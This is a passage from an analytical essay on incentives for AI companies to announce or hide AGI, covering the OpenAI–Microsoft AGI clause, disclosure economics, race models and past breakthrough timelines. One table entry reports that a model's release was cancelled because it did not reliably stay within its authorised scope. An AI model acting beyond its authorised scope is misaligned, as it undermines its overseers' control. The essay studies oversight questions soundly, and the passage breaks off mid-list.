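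Accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition. In the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI could reach AGI only by meeting the profit test. In the later account that The Decoder relays, the companies added the test to the existing clause as an extra category called "Sufficient AGI". The later account seems more likely, because OpenAI's public description of its governance still used the Charter's wording when O'Brien quoted it in April 2024. How much Microsoft stood to lose is also unclear. According to The Decoder, one source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that is right, the clause was much weaker than OpenAI's description suggested.

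People often summarise the test as "AGI means $100 billion in profit", but OpenAI did not need to have earned the money. Its board had to determine that the technology was capable of earning it, and Microsoft had to approve the method. That made the test a forecast. As an invented example, suppose the board expected a system to make a profit of $10 billion a year:

- If the method counts ten years of profit, the total is $100 billion and the system passes.
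- If it counts five years, the total is $50 billion and the system fails.
- If it counts ten years but discounts later profits by 10% a year, as investors often do because they would rather have money sooner, the total is about $61 billion and the system fails.

Microsoft could therefore have influenced the result without disputing what the system could do. OpenAI was also losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It could have made the finding earlier based on a forecast, but Microsoft would have had good reason to doubt the forecast.

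A test based on profits already earned would have been easier to check, because those profits appear in a company's accounts. But it would have detected AGI years late, and would never have detected it in a model that OpenAI kept to itself. Testing for the ability to earn profits avoided these problems but made the result much easier to dispute.

Both versions of the test were reasonable ways to decide when investors had received enough, but neither measured how intelligent OpenAI's systems were. A narrow program that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do any office job might earn very little if several rivals sold something just as good.

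### The argument in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for a possible stock market listing. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld it. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to reduce Microsoft's existing 20% share of its revenue. Yet Windows Central's *Is AGI finally in OpenAI's grasp?* describes reports that OpenAI had considered dropping the clause to attract more investment from Microsoft. This suggests that OpenAI valued the clause at least partly as something to bargain with.

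The two chief executives also disagreed about AGI itself. Altman suggested that it was close. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy, a rate at which the economy would double in a little over seven years. Statisticians could check whether growth had reached that rate, but probably only long after a capable system existed. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", which would have delayed Microsoft's loss of rights.

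Each man took the position that suited his company. That is a reason to discount what they said about AGI that year, but it doesn't prove that either was insincere. Nadella may have thought the idea was silly. In August 2025, Altman questioned whether the term "AGI" was useful, even though his company still had an interest in reaching it.

Microsoft also knew less about OpenAI's technology than its position might suggest. It had hired Mustafa Suleyman to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, and he reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology. His teams struggled to understand how OpenAI got its models to reason step by step. If a partner that had invested about $13 billion had this much trouble learning how the models worked, everyone else would probably have learned very little from a public announcement alone.

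### The expert panel

OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in the restructured company and kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If the rate was still 20%, every $10 billion of revenue meant $2 billion for Microsoft.
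- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to keep its models within certain limits on computing power.

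The second of these terms covered research, and OpenAI counted models intended only for internal deployment as research. Verification that OpenAI had reached AGI could therefore have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's unreleased work, at the time when outsiders would most have wanted someone outside OpenAI to have access to it.

The panel was an improvement over a board that judged its own company's claim. But it would only have acted after OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI announced no way for the panel, Microsoft or anyone else to start the process. The panel could therefore guard against a false claim of AGI, but not against OpenAI reaching AGI and keeping it secret.

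OpenAI also left out most of what people would need to judge the panel. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked who would sit on it, who would choose them and how they would decide. The article still called AGI "a formal, technical milestone" under the new deal, though nothing in the announcement supports that. A week later, The Decoder complained that there was still no clear definition of AGI and no information about the panel's members or criteria. Experts chosen and paid by OpenAI might well have been less independent than those chosen by both companies. Any panel would also have needed enough access to test the model properly.

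The panel might also have struggled to pick a standard from OpenAI's own statements. In 2024 the company had a five-level scale of AI progress, which included an AI that could do the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked whether an AI at the fourth level, able to help with inventions, would qualify as AGI, and where superintelligence belonged on the scale. By March 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was describing the first AGI as just one point on a continuous path, but the panel would still have had to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the company had reached it.

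### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their arrangements had not changed. According to the statement, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but the companies did not publish either.

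The terms did change two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. OpenAI could therefore no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to offer its products through any cloud provider.

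Willison concluded that the clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had too. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in the announcement and has not published the full contract. But it is a strong one, since none of the announced terms depends on AGI.

The table sets out how a finding of AGI would have worked under each version.

| Version | Who decided | Standard | Who gained from the timing | What the public would have learned |
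|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence | OpenAI's board | The Charter's definition | OpenAI if early, Microsoft if late | The board's verdict, if OpenAI announced it |
| 2023 addition (reported) | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI if early, Microsoft if late | Perhaps a profit forecast, but little about the system's abilities |
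| October 2025 | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Unpublished | OpenAI if early, Microsoft if late | Perhaps the panel's verdict; OpenAI promised no report |
| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the announced terms show | None | Neither, under the announced terms | Nothing through this contract |

The timing column simplifies OpenAI's interests in the early years. OpenAI could have lost more than it gained by declaring AGI if Microsoft had withdrawn its support in response. Microsoft's interests also became more mixed, because its 27% stake would give it a share of any rise in OpenAI's value after AGI.

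### What disappeared with it

The usual worry about the clause was that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon in order to escape its obligations. But the clause also gave OpenAI a reason not to hide AGI if it had built it, because staying quiet would have meant continuing to share revenue and technology that it might have been entitled to keep. Under the terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI gains nothing from Microsoft by declaring AGI, so it no longer has that reason to disclose it.

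Microsoft had the opposite incentive. It had money at stake, lawyers, and more access to the technology than the public, so it would probably have examined a declaration closely. But it would also have been biased towards rejecting a true one. An independent panel could have helped correct for that bias if the companies had given it clear criteria and good access to the model.

OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, a little over four months after the April terms. Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's personal opinion that the company had reached AGI would probably not have counted as a declaration by OpenAI. A formal declaration would have gone to the panel, which would have had to decide what AGI meant and whether Astra qualified. Under the April terms, executives were freer to state an honest opinion, but there was no known formal procedure for anyone else to check it.

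### Who at OpenAI can declare AGI now

OpenAI's public account of its governance used to assign this decision to the board, but *Our structure*, as it stood in early November 2026, does not assign it to anyone.

The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is the most obvious candidate. It has ten independent directors as well as Altman, and it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so its board may someday have to decide whether AGI exists. Its members would have some interest in the outcome, since almost all of them also sit on the company's board and the Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025.

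The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. It would be a natural place for staff to bring evidence that a model had reached AGI, but OpenAI does not list deciding whether one has among the committee's duties. Executives can call a model AGI at any time, and the page does not explain when such a statement would become the company's official position.

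## What theories of incentive predict about announcing or concealing

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft apparently no longer rewards the company for declaring AGI, but it still has other incentives, some to announce AGI and some to conceal it. Economists have worked out when a company with private information will reveal it, and AI researchers have modelled what happens when competitors learn about each other's progress. This research cannot predict what a particular company will do, but it helps to show which conditions favour disclosure or secrecy.

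### Reasons to announce

The most obvious reason to announce AGI is money. Investors will probably pay more for shares in a company they believe has AGI or is close to it, and Anthropic had just listed its shares in an $81 billion offering when Tech Trenches wrote about it in late 2026. Customers also prefer suppliers who seem to have the best model, so a company with an unannounced lead may lose sales to a rival with a worse product.

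Announcing results also helps with recruitment. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation with peers and future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. He added that publishing can bring prestige and let managers compare in-house research with outside standards. A company that never publishes may therefore find it harder to tell how good its own systems are.

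Scientists get credit for being first, so a company that delays publishing a discovery risks losing the credit to someone else. This gives it a reason to publish the discovery, but not to reveal the system that made it. Anthropic got the credit for its result on the Riemann hypothesis while keeping the model to itself.

Companies also want the public and governments to see them as legitimate. A company that asks for new laws has to show that there is a problem for those laws to solve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a legal speed limit on AI development. Tech Trenches points out that his argument rests on the claim that AI is already accelerating its own development. Anthropic therefore has a political reason, as well as a commercial one, to publish evidence of this acceleration.

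### Reasons to conceal

Rivals learn from an announcement what is possible and sometimes how to do it, and thieves and foreign intelligence services learn where to look. How much they learn depends on the details it includes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats a model's family and a company's allocation of computing power as sensitive because they could reveal the company's strategy, and would have auditors and regulators learn the model's family before the public does.

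A developer might also conceal AGI to avoid government intervention. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities could make nationalisation of the leading AI projects more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where to step in. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo compares an AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which he says hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear a shutdown too, along with public backlash and general chaos.

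A published test result can also become evidence in court. If a company reports that its model can break into networks, and the model later does so, the victims can argue that the company knew about the danger. Keeping a model in-house avoids some legal duties. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that current rules apply mainly when a developer releases a system externally, and that internal use gives outsiders none of the signals a release would.

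A developer can gain more from keeping AGI secret than from announcing it. It can use the system to do research while its rivals carry on with worse tools. It can also trade on being the first to know that an important technology has become feasible, a way to profit that Bostrom describes and that economists recognised long before modern AI. For example, a developer whose model could do most of an accountant's work might bet against accounting firms before telling anyone, if the law allowed it.

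### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose a company can prove good news at no cost, and everyone knows it has news, good or bad. If it stays silent, outsiders will suspect that the news is bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Economists call the result "unravelling", because one group of companies after another stops benefiting from silence.

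Suppose each company has news worth some amount *v*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A company that announces its news proves its *v*, and outsiders value the company at that amount. Outsiders can't tell silent companies apart, so they value each at the average for the silent group.

If every company stayed silent, that average would be 50, so companies worth more than 50 would do better by speaking. The silent group would then run from 0 to 50 and average 25, so companies worth more than 25 would speak too. The average would keep halving until only a company with worthless news had no reason to speak.

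If this theory described AI developers, hidden AGI would not be a concern. A company with a highly capable model would be the first to announce it, and people would infer that any company that stayed silent had nothing to show.

### How costs protect a secret

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure costs something. The cost might be help to competitors, a greater risk of theft or unwelcome attention from a government. In the illustration, a company that speaks at cost *c* ends up with *v* − *c*. Let *t* be the value at which a company doesn't care whether it speaks. The silent companies then run from 0 to *t* and average *t*/2, so:

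*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 10, companies worth more than 20 disclose. A company worth 15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 5, while outsiders value a silent company at 10. If disclosure costs 50 or more, no company discloses.

With a fixed cost, the companies with the best news are always the most likely to speak. That may be wrong for AI, because a more capable system is also more attractive to thieves, more alarming to governments and more useful for secret research. Suppose that disclosure is free for news worth up to 80 and costs 60 above that. The silent group can then contain both the weakest companies and the strongest, and its average must equal the new threshold *t*:

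*t* = (*t*²/2 + 1,800) ÷ (*t* + 20)

The 20 is the width of the band from 80 to 100, and 1,800 is that width times the band's average value of 90. The solution is about 43.

| Cost of disclosure | Who speaks | Value of a silent company to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone with news worth more than 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Companies above 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Companies above 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Nobody | 50 |
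| 0 up to 80, then 60 | Companies between about 43 and 80 | About 43 |

In the last row, a company worth 95 would be left with 35 if it spoke but gets 43 by saying nothing. Just under a third of the silent companies have news worth more than 80, and the rest have little to report. An outsider can't tell from a company's silence which kind it is.

With the same numbers, there is another stable outcome, in which everyone speaks. If outsiders treat silence as proof that a company is worthless, a company with news worth 90 would rather disclose it and keep 30 after the cost than stay silent and get nothing. So whether the strongest companies speak depends partly on how outsiders interpret silence. If every developer routinely published its best internal scores, one that stopped would attract suspicion, and the prospect of that might keep it publishing. But if disclosure cost more than 100, perhaps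 because a government would take over the project, the strongest companies would stay silent whatever outsiders thought of them.

### Doubt about whether there is any news

Outsiders may also be unsure whether a silent company has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt lets companies withhold bad news, because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that have no news.

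Suppose that disclosure is free again, but only half of the companies have learned their *v*. The others have nothing to announce and are worth 50 on average. Companies that know their *v* is below about 41 stay silent, because the uninformed companies raise the average of the silent group. If 90% of companies have learned their *v*, the threshold falls to about 24.

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, outsiders can easily doubt what a developer's silence means. The developer may have run no suitable test, or have run one and disliked the answer. It could even avoid testing so that it could honestly say it did not know. An outside review reduces this doubt. After METR's review of Anthropic, people could at least be sure that the company had measurements of how much AI was speeding up its research.

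Dye's version explains why companies hide bad news, and whether AGI is bad news depends on who hears it. A model that can do most office work may delight investors but alarm regulators or trade unions. If a developer cares most about an audience that would be alarmed, it has the most reason to hide its most capable system. It can stay silent because outsiders may think it hasn't checked what the system can do.

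### What these models leave out

The incentive models assume that a company can keep quiet but can't lie. This assumption fits a computer-checked proof reasonably well, but it fits the claim "we have reached AGI" poorly, because a company with an ordinary AI system can say that as easily as a company with an extraordinary one.

The worked example also gives each company one decision, at one moment. A real developer can wait six months before speaking, or publish its scores and hide its method. It may not know its own *v*, because poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. The example also assumes that a company cares only about what outsiders think it is worth. A company about to sell shares might care a great deal about that, but one with enough cash for several years might care much less. The executives who decide may also consider their own pay and reputations.

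### When rivals know too much

Rivals' responses to an announcement can hurt the company that made it, but they may also affect everyone else's safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

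Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice. They did this for three levels of knowledge. With *n* teams, the choices are as follows, up to a maximum safety level of 1:

- If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all choose *s* = μ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own ability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
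- If every team knows every ability, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The last formula explains most of the danger from public information. A leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front, while a leader whose lead is larger than *e* can afford to be completely safe. Putting two teams into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

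| What teams know | Strong enmity (*e* = 1), ability matters a lot (μ = 2) | Milder enmity (*e* = 0.5), ability matters less (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout their model. But modern developers can't choose complete ignorance, because they test their own models constantly. Their realistic choice is between the second and third rows, and which is safer depends on the circumstances. In the right-hand column, publishing every team's ability makes a disaster less likely. A team that knows only that its own system is weak will take risks with safety, so if both teams are weak, the winner is certain to have taken those risks. If the teams know each other's ability, the leader takes large risks only when the other team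 is close behind.

A developer could use this model to defend secrecy in a close and bitter race, but the defence is limited. The model contains no regulators, customers or voters who might respond to the information, and the teams choose their precautions only once. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

More recent models let companies keep responding to each other, and secrecy looks more harmful in them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rival isn't secretly speeding up.

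Some experimental evidence supports the fear that news of a rival's lead could make a laggard reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led participants to take unsafe actions, which paid more at once and moved them ahead faster but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. The setting was artificial, and a company that guesses it is behind may behave the same way without an announcement. Racing may also cause secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

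### Openness about what?

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness that these models treat as one. If developers share their algorithms and source code, weaker competitors catch up, and the leader may no longer be able to pause without losing its lead. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of the system is ready. In a close race, a team that spends those six months may lose to a less careful one.

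He was much more favourable to openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. He saw both benefits and risks in openness about capabilities, the kind that an announcement of AGI would involve. It would help society to prepare, and might direct more money to safety when the risk was high, but it could also intensify the race.

Bostrom also considered a project that starts open and closes at the critical moment. This could bring the early benefits of openness without most of the later drawbacks. But if a company can close whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. By the same reasoning, a record of publishing good benchmark results doesn't show that a company would publish a result indicating it had reached AGI.

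Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that he had worried too little about a small group gaining too much power. If he is right about the rivals, announcing AGI would do less harm than the 2013 model implies, and the public would lose more from secrecy.

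### Why the best models may stay inside

Some writers think the balance of motives is shifting towards concealment. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that, over time, a leading developer will have more to lose and less to gain from releasing its best model. He proposed a rule to prevent this, but his account of the incentives does not depend on it.

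Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help research. Staff have to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure access through cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. They also have to train the model for tasks such as making slides, which an AI researcher hardly needs. This work slows a company racing to build the next model. Patel also thinks releases may become very unpopular once each one threatens another group of jobs, and that companies may fear a strong government reaction.

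The gap in ability between a developer's internal and public models can grow even if the delay before release stays the same. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, an internal model six months ahead of the public one contains about as much progress as the company used to make in a year.

Patel, however, expects companies to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes figures Patel took from a leaked investor letter. By these figures, Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, not company accounts, but they fit with Anthropic's reports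 that Claude does a growing share of its research.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a similar prediction more than a year earlier. It argued that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can replace them may be worth more inside the company than on the market. A company that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could get far ahead of its competitors. It might then keep its best system off the market so that they couldn't use it, and stop talking about its progress so that they wouldn't try harder to catch up.

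Stix and colleagues' clearest example of a company that plans to skip ordinary products is Safe Superintelligence, which says its one goal and only product is a safe superintelligence. They infer that any AGI it built along the way would very likely stay inside the company. They acknowledge, though, that they found only limited public evidence about what companies do with internal models.

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project goes furthest in predicting concealment. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that three to nine months typically passed between the first appearance of a frontier capability and its announcement, and he predicted that leaders would try to hide AGI for longer. He expected that only a few teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the newest systems could do.

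Kokotajlo expects the company to tell a few officials in confidence, including the White House, but not the public. He reasons that if its leaders didn't tell the president and an employee spoke out, they would risk a shutdown. If the president already knew, he might regard the employee as a traitor. Someone who asked only whether the company had told the government would count this as disclosure.

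### What could keep the gap small

These predictions are about a company that leads, expects to stay in the lead, and can afford to give up sales. A company in second place loses customers and gains little from secrecy if a competitor releases something as good as the model it has kept internal. A commenter replying to the forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1* doubts the whole scenario for similar reasons, because it seems to need a sudden jump in ability and the commenter would expect a great deal of competition.

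A developer that withholds its best product also makes its own research harder to fund, until it no longer needs the benefits of serving users, which Patel thinks will eventually happen. If 70% of a company's computing power earns nothing from customers, revenue from the other 30% and money from investors must pay for all of it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model of a race in which internal capabilities produce profit and risk only some time after a company develops them. Secrecy is expensive under this assumption because a capability earns nothing at first. The assumption fits an AI system that is useful only as a product. It fits much less well if the system is already speeding up research, because the company then benefits immediately and the danger may begin immediately too.

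Developers can also have more ordinary reasons for holding a model back. In the accounts Mills collected, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worried that unreleased models were unsafe to release. A company that acted on this fear would widen the gap without intending to deceive.

### Why companies may claim too much

The need for funding may instead lead a company to exaggerate what it has built. An executive who says "we have AGI", or more vaguely that a model is extraordinarily powerful, may attract investors, customers and recruits, and nobody can prove the claim false.

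A claim of danger can serve this purpose too. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to say "most powerful". Tech Trenches argues that each of the industry's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. For instance, Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing, and that index funds had to buy the shares the same day.

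Another reason the coincidences are weak evidence is that almost any warning in autumn 2026 would have fallen near a major event at Anthropic. The company released major models in September and November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November. The motive to exaggerate is still real, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the warnings.

A company's claim that its model is dangerous is more believable if the company gives up profit by holding the model back. But it gives up that profit only if it could have sold the model in the first place. Leaked Anthropic drafts described Mythos as very expensive to serve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision to restrict the model.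 Around the same time, OpenAI closed its video service Sora, which was reportedly costing about $1 million a day, and said it needed the chips for other work. If Anthropic lacked the chips to offer Mythos widely, it gave up less by restricting it, and the restriction is weaker evidence of danger.

A developer can also overclaim and conceal at the same time, by boasting about a model to investors while withholding the method from rivals and the model from everyone. This brings much of the benefit of an announcement with few of the drawbacks, and leaves outsiders very little to check. The law may limit how far a listed company can go. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and argues on that basis that Anthropic really did move the start of a training run, a change the company disclosed to investors before it told the public.

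## What developers have done with earlier breakthroughs

Developers have reasons both to announce AGI and to keep quiet about it, so it helps to look at what they have done with earlier breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had models well ahead of anything the public could use, and for several of them the dates of the advance and its disclosure are now public. None of these models is generally considered AGI, but these cases are the closest evidence of how a company behaves when it knows something important about its own technology that outsiders don't.

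The delay in the table runs from the earliest date the company is known to have had the capability to the day the public first heard of it. The model itself often came out later, or never.

| Case | Inside the company by | Public heard of it | Delay | What the public got, and how | Reason given for the timing or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Announcement, test results and the model; method withheld | Safety testing; for the method, competition and safety |
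| Q*, later o1 | November 2023 or earlier | 22 November 2023 | Unknown | Leak; the o1 model followed almost ten months later | None known |
| Olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 3–4 days | Announcement and written solutions; model withheld | Experimental research model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | Leak, then announcement in April 2026 | About 2 months | Restricted release, then a wider one in June | Danger of misuse |
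| Navier–Stokes proof | A weekend in early September 2026 | The following Tuesday | 2–3 days | Announcement of the result; model withheld | None known |
| 722 mathematics manuscripts | Model by early September 2026; most results undated | 6 October 2026 | Unknown | Manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs; model withheld | To share progress in mathematics |
| Riemann proof | 15–16 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 4–5 days | An employee's note and a computer-checkable proof; model withheld | "A constraint to respect" |
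| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 or earlier | 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Leak; release cancelled | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

### Models that stayed inside for months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. When it launched ChatGPT that November, the chatbot ran on an older, weaker model, so for three and a half months the public debated a system that OpenAI had already surpassed. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for dangers before OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI published the model's exam results in a technical report but withheld its size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

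GPT-4 shows that the public can be more than half a year behind a developer without anyone trying to deceive it. Testing a model takes time, and OpenAI was preparing a product throughout. Nothing suggests that the company meant to hide GPT-4 for good.

The public heard about Q*, an OpenAI project, through a leak. On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then agreed to reinstate Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at the company believed Q* might be a step towards AGI, although its model was only solving mathematics at the level of schoolchildren. Altman later called the report an "unfortunate leak" and declined to discuss it. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and press reports traced it to Q*.

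If those reports are right, the leak contained the important news, but in a form few people could have used. Somebody who heard that a secret system could do school arithmetic might reasonably have dismissed the news, because the score was unimpressive. The training method was the important part, and OpenAI went on to develop it into models that worked through problems step by step. Even when OpenAI released o1, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

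Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages. The model's name leaked before Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, and at first only selected partners could use it. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The newsletter criticizes Anthropic for giving this explanation months later. The size of the lead is Anthropic's own estimate. Still, the restricted release let some outsiders test the model, which an announcement alone would not have done.

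Anthropic's public disclosures can also go unnoticed. The company listed the delay to its next training run among the risks in its prospectus of 26 October, but the delay made headlines only five weeks later, when Amodei described it in an essay.

### Results that came out within days

Mathematical results have reached the public much faster than models have. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The contestants had sat the second of their two papers three days earlier. OpenAI published the model's solutions but said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months.

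OpenAI publicized a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, just as quickly in September 2026. The equations are the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Scientific American reported that OpenAI developed the proof over a weekend with an internal model, and that its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck was briefing the press by Tuesday.

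Competition probably contributed to the speed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but took on this problem in a personal capacity, had spent almost a year on related questions using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison writes that they had a breakthrough on 15 August and that each team then heard rumours about the other's work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress. Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origin. Whoever is right, a company that withheld such a result for six months would very likely have lost the credit for it.

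On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model and warned that the results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Hundreds of results are far better evidence of ability than one, but they are all in a single subject, and a collection of successes is poor evidence of how often a model fails.

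Early disclosure can also be wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that he marks a problem "open" when he personally knows of no solution. Weil deleted the post. The correction was quick because the claim was specific and Bloom knew how to check it.

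### The Riemann proof

When Anthropic published its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, it wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. By mid-November, Alpöge believed he had a full proof that used a different approach. A timeline that he says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026).

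According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge said that the proof came together late on Sunday, 15 November, and that he then messaged Amodei to ask about announcing it. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge posted a four-page note on his own website the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as writing that "there was a constraint to respect" and that the company's leadership shared his view of how to proceed. He called the timing "horrible" and denied that there was a cynical reason for it.

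He did not name the constraint. The share sale seems the most likely one, but that is a guess. In any case, people who bought shares on the first day could not have known about the proof, while some of Anthropic's leaders apparently did. The delay was only a few days, and Alpöge may have needed some of that time to check the work, but even a short delay can matter a lot to someone making a decision during it.

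Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment. Mills later reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The public therefore learned what may be the most striking fact about Anthropic's internal models from one employee's website.

Mathematicians could check the proof without the model because Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. It ran to 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

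- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file.
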